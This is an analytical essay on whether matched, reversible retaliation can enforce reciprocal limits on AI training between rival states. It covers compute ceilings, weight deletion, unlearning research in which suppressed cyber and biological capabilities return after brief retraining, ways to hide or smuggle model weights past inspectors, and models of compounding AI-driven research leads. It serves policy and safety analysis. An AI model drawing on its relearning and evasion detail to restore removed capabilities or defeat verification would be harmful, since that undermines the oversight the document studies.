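# Irreversible and compounding AI capability gains as obstacles to proportional retaliation

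## What a matched response is and what it assumes

A reciprocal limit is a restriction that each side keeps on condition that the other keeps it too. Most arms control between rival states rests on such limits, because no court or police force can punish a violation and each side must rely on its own ability to respond. If one side exceeds the limit, the other can make a matched response, which means exceeding the same limit by the same amount and returning to it when the violator does. Researchers have begun to work out what reciprocal limits on the development of artificial intelligence (AI) might look like, but there are reasons to doubt that a matched response would work as well for AI as it does for missiles.

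### Fifty launchers

Suppose two states agree to deploy no more than 500 missile launchers each. One deploys 550. The other notices and also deploys 550, which erases the violator's lead of 50. Some months later they settle the dispute and each withdraws 50 launchers, returning both arsenals to the agreed limit.

A matched response works only if the responding side can measure the breach and an equal reply restores the balance. Both sides must also be able to undo what they did, and there must be time to reply before the lead gained from the breach has had its effect.

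Launchers are easy to count, and the count determines the size of a matched response. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on work by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe to contrast missile silos, which are large and stay where they are, with a fermenter that might produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Under START I, a US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, inspectors from each side kept a round-the-clock presence at certain facilities of the other and checked every vehicle and container big enough to hold a forbidden item (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*).

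Whether the other government meant to break the limit can matter as much as the count, but a count does not settle that question. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, trace the end of restraint over bombing cities in the Second World War to August 1940, when German crews hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler answered with the Blitz, and neither side went back to the earlier rule.

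The claim that an equal reply restores the balance rests on the assumptions that 50 launchers on one side are worth about as much as 50 on the other, and that it matters little who had them first. Both are roughly true for missiles. The violator's lead of 50 launchers is still 50 half a year after it finishes building them, and owning 550 launchers does little to speed up the next 50.

Both the violator and the state that replied must be able to undo what they did. If the replying state can't, its reply becomes a permanent escalation. Launchers meet this condition because they can be dismantled while inspectors watch. A state that still has 500 launchers is also in no immediate danger from a rival with 550, so it has months to build more.

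### Matched replies in practice

Fear of retaliation in kind seems to restrain states. Before ratifying the 1925 Geneva Protocol against gas warfare, Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that the agreement would no longer bind them if another country broke it. Lamberth and Scharre describe these declarations and cite a study by the political scientist James Morrow of law-of-war violations in 48 interstate wars from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Morrow's evidence covers only conduct in war, however. It indicates that states retaliate, but not whether retaliation makes the violator comply again.

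New START, the US-Russian treaty that began limiting strategic nuclear forces in 2011, provides a peacetime example of a matched response designed to be reversible. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and announced in February 2023 that it was suspending its participation. On June 1, 2023, the United States responded with countermeasures. The State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called them "proportionate, reversible". According to the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal*, the United States stopped sending daily notices about the status and location of its treaty-limited weapons, refused inspections on its own territory, and withheld telemetry, the flight data that a missile transmits during a test. The Arms Control Association also reported that the United States continued to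 publish its overall totals twice a year but left out the detailed figures.

After Russia withheld information, the United States did the same. Washington added no launchers above the limit, and both governments said they would keep to the treaty's numerical limits. Washington could give an order to resume nearly everything it had suspended. But a reply can be proportionate and easy to withdraw and still fail to change the other side's conduct. This one did not bring Russia back, and Wasil and colleagues found that Moscow was still rejecting talks in 2024.

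### Where missiles fit badly

Missiles do not meet the four conditions perfectly either. A state that builds and tests 50 extra missiles learns something from every flight, such as how far the guidance drifts or how the warhead behaves on re-entry. If it then withdraws the launchers, its engineers still have that knowledge, and it still has the factory, the tooling and the trained workforce. Lamberth and Scharre note that New START allowed production and capped the quantities each side could possess. Its negotiators also dropped START I's continuous monitoring at missile plants.

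A violator keeps some of the gain from a missile breach. If *G* is its whole advantage, the retained gain *R* is the part it still has after it stops the forbidden activity. For launchers, *R* is a small share of *G*, because a missile is a threat only while it is ready to fire. For a trained AI model, *R* may be close to the whole of *G*. The difference between missiles and AI is therefore one of degree, but it looks large, and the reason is how developers make a model.

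### How an AI model comes about, and where a limit could fall

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on its weights, the hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers it may acquire in training. Developers start with random weights. A program then feeds the model some text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment, called a token, with the actual one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. A training run repeats this over trillions of tokens.

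That takes compute, meaning chips and the operations they perform, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). For the simplest designs a common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens).

A model with 5 trillion weights that trains on 33 trillion tokens would need about 10²⁷ FLOP.

When the training run ends, the model's weights are stored in a set of files. Anyone who has the files can run the model on far fewer chips than it took to train it. Developers usually train the model further on smaller sets of chosen examples, reward it for correct solutions, and connect it to software tools. They then deploy it as a public service, to selected customers, or internally, where only the developer or its government uses it and its existence can be kept secret. Some gains come at this stage because, as Daley points out, letting a model reason for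 longer when it answers can add new capabilities without another training run.

Arms control can apply at any stage of a weapon's life, from research through production to use, and the same is true of an AI model.

| Stage | What an agreement could limit | What the other side would need to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | The number, type or location of chips | Chip sales, data centres, power supply |
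| Training run | The operations that go into one run | Records of how large clusters used their chips |
| Weights | Copying, transfer or publication of the files | Storage and networks, where a copy may leave little trace |
| Later tuning | Operations after the first run, or the skills a developer trains for | Many short jobs on modest numbers of chips |
| Deployment | Who uses the model, for what, and on how many chips | Public services, which are easy to see, and internal deployment, which is not |

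### A ceiling on training compute

The simplest case is a ceiling on the size of a training run. Suppose two rival states each promise that no run under their jurisdiction will use more than, for illustration, 10²⁷ FLOP. If one chip delivers 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a cluster of 100,000 chips delivers 10²⁰ and reaches the ceiling in 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. The same run would take more than three years on 10,000 chips. A run at three times the ceiling would take the larger cluster most of a year.

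People who design agreements are drawn to compute because of these magnitudes. A big training run needs many chips working together and a great deal of electricity, and it leaves evidence before the model is finished. Daley defends compute as a near-term target for verification on these grounds. The agreement Daley analyzes is milder than a ceiling. The United States and China would have to declare runs above a threshold and let each other monitor them, but both could go on developing as they liked. A ceiling requires actual restraint, so it raises the question of retaliation more sharply.

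But compute is a much poorer measure than a launcher count. The other side fears the launcher itself, whereas FLOP are only an input to the model it fears. Better algorithms can let a run below the ceiling produce a model that the ceiling was supposed to prevent. A developer might also split one run across several firms or countries, and the parties would then have to agree on how to add up the pieces. If one state has better methods, the same amount of excess compute will give it a better model. A response that matches the breach in FLOP may therefore be too weak or too strong to restore the balance.

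No reciprocal limit on training is in force as of early December 2026, though the United States and China have begun to talk. In September, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November.

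When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. China's official account had one line about AI, which mentioned preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. Thorbecke (2026) reports both statements in *The AI arms race has a new front* and had hoped for more. Trump also warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The most definite result concerned the use of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement that the leaders agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. According to the same article, they will next meet in mid-December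 at the G20 summit in Miami.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) reports that Bessent rejected a pause in AI development in September, arguing that China would not pause either. The paper allows that Chinese cooperation might or might not change the calculation. Bessent's argument is at least about reciprocity, but it leaves open what the United States would do if China promised to hold back and then broke the promise.

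### Two obstacles and a design question

Suppose one state secretly completes a training run at three times a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, then stops when the other finds out and protests. The violator has no further run to cancel, and it still has the weights, perhaps in several places, along with whatever its researchers learned. Daley writes that a regime that discovers a run only after the violator has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". Stopping the activity therefore removes little of the advantage, whereas with launchers it removes most of it. If the second state responds by training a model of equal size, the two may be level again, but each now has a model that the ceiling was meant to prevent, and neither can show the other that it has deleted every copy.

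The other obstacle is that the lead may grow while the second state prepares its reply. AI models already help to develop their successors, and the Center for American Progress expects that work to become increasingly automated. If greater capability speeds up further progress, gains compound, and a state that is three months ahead could be six months ahead by the time its rival has finished a matching run. Matching the original gain would then no longer close the gap. How far this happens is disputed, because methods also spread from leaders to followers, which narrows gaps. The answer could affect whether states would sign at all. Daley thinks reciprocal monitoring is most plausible when neither side expects a small, temporary lead to turn into a lasting monopoly. A leader that did expect this would have no reason to give its rival early warning.

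The design problem is to find a response to a breach that is strong enough to matter but can still be reversed. Daley suggests graduated consequences such as tougher inspections or the suspension of reciprocal market access. Like the American countermeasures of 2023, these are easy to lift, but they let the violator keep its new model. Training a rival model does more to offset the violator's gain, but it is about as hard to undo as the breach. Intermediate responses change how the state deploys models it already has, or switch on computing power that it can later switch off.

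Reversibility matters most when the accusation that prompted the response is wrong. A state that responded by refusing inspections can readmit the inspectors within days. If it responded by training a model above the ceiling, it has committed the only real breach and cannot reliably reverse it.

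## What remains after a training breach ends

Some parts of the retained gain *R* from a run at three times the 10²⁷ FLOP ceiling are much easier to take back than others.

| What the run leaves | What giving it back would mean | Could an inspector confirm it? | How fast the violator could regain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights on the training cluster | Deleting the files | Yes, on machines the inspector can reach | Within hours from a copy, or months by retraining |
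| Copies elsewhere | Finding and deleting every one | No | At once, if a single copy survives |
| Saved outputs | Deleting text, code and worked solutions | No, they look like other files | Quickly with the model, slowly without it |
| Algorithmic insights | Nothing literal, though the violator could share them | Only in part, by checking the methods in later runs | It never loses them |
| Staff experience | Moving people to other work | Where they work, yes, but not what they know | As soon as they return |
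| Results found with the model | Disclosing software flaws so that others can fix them | Each flaw, yes, but not that the list is complete | Only by finding new flaws, once the owner has fixed the old ones |
| Chips | Surrendering, sealing or dismantling them | Largely, by counting | Months for new chips, or at once if it breaks a seal |

### Chips, findings and saved outputs

Chips are the closest equivalent to launchers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who would visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that none could be removed unnoticed. It also discusses verifying a chip's location by how quickly it responds to servers in different parts of the world, though a state that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the response. But the violator probably owned most of its chips before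 the breach. Taking them away would make another training run harder but would not recover anything from the finished one.

A capable model can also produce findings that stay useful after the model is deleted. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US company Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers, because models of its class were good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to be dangerous in the wrong hands. A violator with such a model might spend a month searching its rival's software, then delete the weights and still have a list of flaws that could fit in a small text file.

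The rival can reduce this part of the gain, because a software flaw is of little use to an attacker once the owner has fixed it. The violator could also disclose its list of flaws, which would loosely amount to giving it back. Engineers could confirm that each disclosed flaw was real, but not that the list was complete. A research finding such as a better chip design can't be patched, so the violator keeps it for good.

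Saved outputs matter because developers can train one model on text that another has produced, which engineers call distillation. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained small, randomly initialized networks to imitate a teacher model's outputs. The new networks learned the skills the teacher displayed, but mostly not the skills the researchers had suppressed in it. A violator could therefore save millions of worked solutions before deleting its model and train a successor on them. A rival with access to the model could do the same. The language models in this experiment had about 100 million weights, so it is unclear how much of a leading model's ability would transfer this way.

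### Deletion, checkpoints and unlearning

Several operations might count as untraining a model's weights, which people sometimes say is impossible. An operator can delete the files. A developer can go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from earlier in the run, or apply machine unlearning, which alters a model to remove a chosen capability and keep the rest.

Deleting a model is technically trivial. At two bytes per weight, a model with 5 trillion weights takes up 10 terabytes, and an operator can overwrite every copy it knows of within a day or so. But 10 terabytes also fits on one large hard drive, so someone can carry a copy out of the building.

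Developers save checkpoints so that a fault does not force them to restart the run from the beginning. On the 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier example, the forbidden run takes about 347 days and passes the ceiling on day 116. If the violator reverts to a checkpoint from that day, it has a lawful model. Those weights were saved before the last 231 days of training, so they can't contain anything from that period.

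An inspector would want to confirm that the checkpoint dates from day 116. A later version of Scher and Thiergart's report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), describes chips that occasionally record a snapshot of their memory, or a short digital fingerprint of it. Inspectors could then re-run segments of the training and check whether they get the recorded weights. The report estimates that this kind of logging is one to five years away. Even with such logs, going back to a checkpoint undoes the breach only if the violator also deletes everything it saved after day 116, and it would still have to prove that it had done so.

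Unlearning would let the violator keep an expensive model and remove only certain skills, such as carrying out cyberattacks. The simplest method reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to increase the error on examples of the unwanted skill, while keeping the error low on examples of what the model should still do. Other methods scramble the model's internal activity when it processes the unwanted material.

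### Whether unlearned capabilities come back

With most unlearning methods, a little further training brings the capability back. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model with 8 billion weights. They took material on cyberattacks and biological hazards from WMDP, a standard test, and split each set 80 to 20 with as little overlap as possible. They applied unlearning to all of it, retrained the model on the 80 percent, and measured its score on the other 20 percent. Because the retraining did not supply the answers to the test questions, a recovered score suggests that the knowledge remained in the weights after unlearning. Guessing would score about 25 percent.

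| Test and method | Original score | After unlearning | After further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber, RMU (a widely used method) | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| Cyber, MLP Breaking with CIR | 57.6 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| Cyber, the same plus the new technique | 57.6 | 25.9 | 31.6 |
| Biology, MLP Breaking alone | 64.0 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| Biology, MLP Breaking with CIR and the new technique | 64.0 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

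RMU also cut the model's score on a general knowledge test from 65.1 to 52.8, so it damaged the model without really removing the skill. The new technique was far more robust and left general knowledge almost unchanged.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by looking at the model's internal activity, which varies a great deal along a few directions and very little along the rest. If σ² is the variance along one direction, they estimate that the share of the unlearning which *T* steps of further training reverse is

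share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−*c*σ²*T*),

where *c* is a positive constant. When *c*σ²*T* is 3, about 95 percent comes back. Along a direction with a hundredth of that variance, only about 3 percent does. Ordinary unlearning makes most of its changes in the high-variance directions, where a few steps of training undo them. The new technique steers the changes into the others.

There was already some evidence that careful unlearning could last. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same attempt to restore the capability. The attempt reversed only the unlearning done after the model's performance on other material had fallen by 0.1 percent. But in the cyber test by Xiao and colleagues, the score climbed back by 17 points when CIR was used without the new technique.

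Weaker unlearning methods take almost no effort to reverse. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which training on as few as ten unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had suppressed.

An inspector who only puts questions to a model could easily miss such a hidden capability. Lee and colleagues trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone, then trained the bilingual model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of the English one. When they then trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the English model learned it. The team made removal last by adding noise to the altered model's weights and then repairing the damage by distillation. At its strongest setting, this method matched a model that had never trained on the unwanted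 material, but it took 60 to 80 percent of the compute needed to train that model from scratch.

In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) studied the removal of documents rather than skills, under conditions that favored the auditor. They fine-tuned small models on 1,000 documents and tried to remove the influence of 200. For comparison, they repeated the fine-tuning from the original checkpoint without those 200. A common test checks whether the removed documents still stand out from ones the model never saw, and a score near 0.5 means that they don't. On one collection of documents, the comparison model scored as far from 0.5 as 0.122, so the test failed a model that had never been fine-tuned on the 200 documents. On the collection where the test did work, they audited three unlearning methods on one of the models. No setting they tried passed the full audit, which required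 removing the documents' influence without harming the rest of the model.

Removing a capability from a model is sometimes possible, and the best methods are improving. But these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the attempts to restore a capability took few resources. A government with its original training data and a large cluster would have much more to work with. More fundamentally, much of this research aims to stop outsiders from recovering a capability in a model that a developer has released. After a breach, the party applying the method is the one its rival distrusts, and it can keep a copy of the original model.

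### Proving that nothing is left

Cryptographers have a partial solution for verifying deletion on hardware that an inspector can reach. *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) cites several papers on proofs of secure erasure, including one about updating the code on small embedded devices. In the basic scheme, the inspector sends a device enough random data to fill its whole memory, then asks for a short calculation that depends on all of that data. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that answers correctly has no room left for what it held before.

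The inspector has to know how much memory the device has and must cut it off from other machines during the test. In principle, inspectors could test a data centre's drives and chips this way and establish that those machines hold no weights, but the test would not reveal a copy on a drive stored elsewhere.

Proofs of unlearning have the same limit. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) proposes that a company give cryptographic proof that it ran an agreed unlearning procedure. But as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, nothing then shows that the company uses the altered model.

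More searching doesn't solve this, because an inspector who visits a thousand sites and finds nothing has learned only about those sites. Perez adds that further training can make a derived model hard to recognise, so an inspector might examine one without knowing it. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. These could well turn up a hidden copy, but if nobody comes forward, that doesn't prove there isn't one.

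It would be better to secure the data centre before there are any weights to copy. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep weights inside, together with close monitoring of the site. If inspectors had watched the building since before the run began, a proof of erasure there would be good but not conclusive evidence that the weights were gone. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a verifier cannot take a cluster's declared outputs at face value, because an operator could encode the real weights in harmless-looking data. And a state that wants to train in secret will avoid the monitored sites, where deletion is easiest to prove, so the weights may have been copied elsewhere long before anyone disables the data centre.

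Controls on chips offer some protection, because a hidden copy of a model does nothing until somebody runs it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty that would forbid clusters of more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of fast memory. A model with 5 trillion weights would need 2.5 terabytes even at half a byte per weight, so it would not fit, though a smaller model distilled from it might. Scher and colleagues also concede that once a model exists that is dangerous to run, governments must control the use of models as well as their training, which requires more invasive measures.

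### What regulators checked when they ordered deletion

Governments can order a company to destroy a model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, did so in 2021. Perez recounts that Everalbum, which ran a photo app, had trained a face-recognition model on its users' pictures without proper consent. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 90 days to destroy any model or algorithm it had developed even partly with that data.

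The FTC received mostly documents in return. Everalbum had to swear under penalty of perjury that it had complied and file a compliance report after a year, which the agency said it would make public, according to MediaPost's *Everalbum Finalizes FTC Settlement, Will Delete Facial-Recognition Algorithms*. The FTC could demand records with ten days' notice and interview employees who agreed to talk. The order set out no procedure for examining Everalbum's computers or looking for copies, though the agency kept its ordinary powers to investigate.

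Perez writes that a 2024 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid also relied on a sworn statement, and banned the chain from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. The ban is probably easier to police than the deletion, because a system used in many shops is harder to hide than a file.

The most recent case also rests on the company's word. In April 2026 the facial-recognition company Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted about three million photos that the dating site OkCupid had given it in 2014. It told the office of a member of Congress that it had also deleted any models trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai did not say how long it had been running those models, and that it is unknown whether derived models persist elsewhere. The underlying settlement restricts what OkCupid and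 its affiliate Match Group may claim about how they handle personal data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026).

The threat of a perjury charge and the chance that a former employee will talk both give a company a reason to comply. No comparable court could punish a government that hides a model from a rival. Even if Everalbum deleted everything, its engineers could still build another face-recognition model, and the order allowed them to do so with pictures from users who had consented.

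### The cost of starting again

Even if the violator deletes every copy of the model and can prove it, its engineers still know which mixtures of data worked, what made the run unstable, and which promising ideas failed at scale. The state could surrender its code and notes, but its engineers would keep much of this knowledge, just as nuclear engineers do when a weapons programme closes.

An agreement can limit what those people do next. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research, few enough for governments to track through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, and would treat an unfamiliar method as evidence of forbidden research. These checks might catch a violator using a new algorithm from the forbidden run, but would be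 much less likely to catch one that applied an approved method with better judgement about the details. Alternatively, the violator could share its insights with the other side to restore the balance between them, but both would then get more out of every permitted FLOP, so the ceiling would restrain them less.

Know-how matters most over time because it reduces the compute needed to start again, and that requirement is falling anyway. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, that the compute the main training run needs to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95 percent confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a factor of about 2.7 a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of two to six. A direct comparison of individual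 models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) produced a median of about ten, but from so little data that the paper calls the method "quite unreliable".

A violator that deletes everything and later rebuilds a model of the same ability can skip the trial runs and false starts. If those used as much compute as the final run, rebuilding would take about half the original compute.

| | Trial runs | Final run | Time for the final run on 100,000 chips | Total cost |
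|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original effort | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 347 days | $3.3 billion |
| Repeat straight after deletion | None | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 347 days | $1.7 billion |
| Repeat a year later | None | 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 129 days | $0.6 billion |

The immediate saving of half comes entirely from know-how, and its size depends on the assumption about trial runs. The further saving after a year comes from general progress in methods. That progress would also help a state that had never cheated, but that state would still have to run its own trials.

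After about 13 months, the efficiency gain reaches a factor of three, so the violator could rebuild its forbidden model with 10²⁷ FLOP without breaking the ceiling. The confidence interval for this time runs from 7 to 23 months.

Progress is less smooth than this calculation implies. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to a single design change, from an older type of network to the transformer that language models now use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The paper also finds far smaller gains in small training runs than in large ones. A given year might therefore bring very little progress, or several years' worth.

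On average, though, replacing a deleted model takes less compute every year. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed falls by a factor of three a year, and conclude that an agreement must restrict algorithmic research as well as compute. Otherwise, the smallest cluster that inspectors need to watch would shrink by the same factor every year, until ordinary consumer computers became dangerous.

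## Whether a small lead grows or fades

After a breach ends, the violator's retained gain may compound, or it may shrink as rivals catch up. If it shrinks, a state could wait rather than retaliate. A simple equation distinguishes the two cases, and researchers have recently begun to measure some of its inputs.

### One growth law, three cases

Let *A* be a state's AI capability on some numerical scale, and suppose that it grows at the rate

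dA/dt = cA^(1+b),

where *c* is a positive constant and *b* describes how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. Two states move along this same curve, and one of them is two months ahead.

If *b* is 0, growth is exponential. *A* grows by the same factor every month, so the ratio between the leader and the follower never changes.

If *b* is below 0, a fixed head start matters less over time. With *b* = −1, for example, *A* rises by the same amount every month. A leader with a two-month head start always stays two months' progress ahead, but that lead is a shrinking share of the total.

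If *b* is above 0, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the ratio widens. With *b* = 1 the solution is

A = 1/(c(T − t)),

where *T* is the date at which the formula runs off to infinity. When the follower is 12 months from its *T*, the leader is only 10 months from the same point on the curve, and the ratio between them is 12/10, or 1.2. When the follower is 3 months away, the leader is 1 month away, and the ratio is 3. So nine months turn a 20 percent advantage into a threefold one, although the follower is still exactly two months behind.

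The size of *b* matters as well as its sign. The table gives the leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's, assuming in every case that the follower starts out growing at 5 percent a month.

| | b = −1 | b = 0 | b = 0.1 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| After 8 months | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| After 17 months | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 3.00 |

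With *b* = 0.1 the lead widens, but *T* is 200 months away, and a government would hardly notice the difference within a year and a half. Compounding threatens a matched response only if *b* is well above 0 or growth is already very fast.

Nobody expects capability to become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the same law, writing *r* for 1 + *b*, and takes *T* to mean that something outside the model must take over before then. Growth might follow the formula for a while and then level off, which would let the follower catch up.

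Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without any such date. If dA/dt = A log(A), capability grows without limit but never reaches infinity in finite time. A head start still gives a growing advantage under this law, because the leader's capability equals the follower's raised to a fixed power. If that power is 1.5, the leader has 1,000 when the follower has 100, and 1,000,000 when the follower has 10,000, so the ratio between them rises from 10 to 100.

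Ord thinks the generation time, which is the time from one AI system to the better system it helps to build, has been neglected. Growth can become infinite by a finite date only if this time shrinks toward zero. If training and testing mean that a new generation always takes at least a month, a two-month lead is at most two generations. That could still be a big lead if each generation is much better than the last, but it can't grow without bound in the final weeks the way the formula for *b* = 1 implies it would.

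### What determines *b*

A model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 gives some idea of where *b* comes from. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β),

where *L* is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because two researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate each other. The exponent β is above 0, because the easy ideas go first and later ones are harder to find.

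With a fixed number of human researchers, *b* is simply −β. That is negative, so a lead fades. But if AI does all the research, better AI also means more labour. Ord treats *A* as the efficiency with which AI turns compute into work, so that *L* equals the compute *C* multiplied by *A*. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β),

and *b* becomes λ − β. Suppose, purely for illustration, that λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. Automating research then moves *b* from −0.4 to +0.2, and a lead that used to fade begins to grow. If β is 0.8 instead, *b* only moves from −0.8 to −0.2 and the lead still fades, just more slowly. Ord points out that this is a model of AI that gets cheaper to run, not of AI that gets more intelligent, so it may understate what is possible.

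The last equation holds *C* constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly defines a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI speeds up progress without any growth in human labour or training compute. This standard is demanding, but it is right for a reciprocal limit because a working agreement would hold compute roughly constant. A violator that has stopped its forbidden run and bought no new chips would extend its lead only if the feedback is strong enough to meet that standard.

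In the simulations in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), even feedback too weak to amplify itself helps a developer reach given levels of capability sooner, and the effect is larger for more distant levels. A brief period of self-amplifying growth can also leave a lasting lead after growth slows. The violator could therefore still be well ahead after the two states return to similar growth rates.

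### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours.

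At that rate, a model with a five-month lead can handle tasks 2^(5/3.6), or about 2.6, times as long. If the leader's model can handle 27-hour tasks, the model of a follower five months behind can handle tasks of about 10 hours.

How much a month's lead matters depends heavily on the doubling time. IFP, an American think tank, was still citing a doubling time of roughly seven months for software engineering in August 2026, and at that rate the same head start amounts to a factor of only 1.6. The change from seven months to 3.6 is not clear evidence that *b* is above 0, because METR has also added harder and more open-ended tasks to its test, and developers have kept adding chips and staff. The growth law describes what happens when those inputs stay fixed, and time horizons alone can't show that.

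A time horizon also does not measure national power, partly because it mostly reflects tasks whose results a computer can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

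A time horizon describes one model doing one task. It leaves out how many copies a state can run at once, which depends on its chips, and whether the state has the factories, soldiers and officials to use the results. A 2.6-fold difference in time horizon might matter a great deal in one field and hardly at all in another. If breaking into a particular network takes a skilled person 20 hours, a model with a 27-hour horizon may well succeed where one with a 10-hour horizon usually fails. If the task takes three hours, both models can probably do it, and the state with more chips has the advantage.

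### METR's investigation at Anthropic

More direct evidence on *b* comes from inside an AI developer. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research and development (R&D). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal performance data, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The data covered both released and unreleased models.

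METR estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thought other factors had played a larger role in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

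These estimates are rough. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives METR's overall range as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. Lorica reports that the figure runs from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

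Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, thought the report showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic said on November 10 that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed.

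A single speed-up can widen a lead without compounding. Suppose a violator is three months ahead, and its new model doubles its pace of work while its rival continues as before. After six months, the violator has done the equivalent of 12 months' work at the old pace and the rival has done six, so the lead has grown from three months' work to nine. If the rival then trains a comparable model and gets the same speed-up, the lead stops growing at that rate. With compounding, the violator's next model would already be speeding up work on the one after it, and the rival would have to match a rising pace.

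### Scarce compute and slow experiments

Whether AI-driven research compounds depends largely on how far extra research labour can speed up progress without extra compute. An AI system may think of an experiment in a minute, but if the experiment involves training a model for three weeks, the developer must still wait three weeks for the result. The developer can run more experiments in parallel only if it has enough chips.

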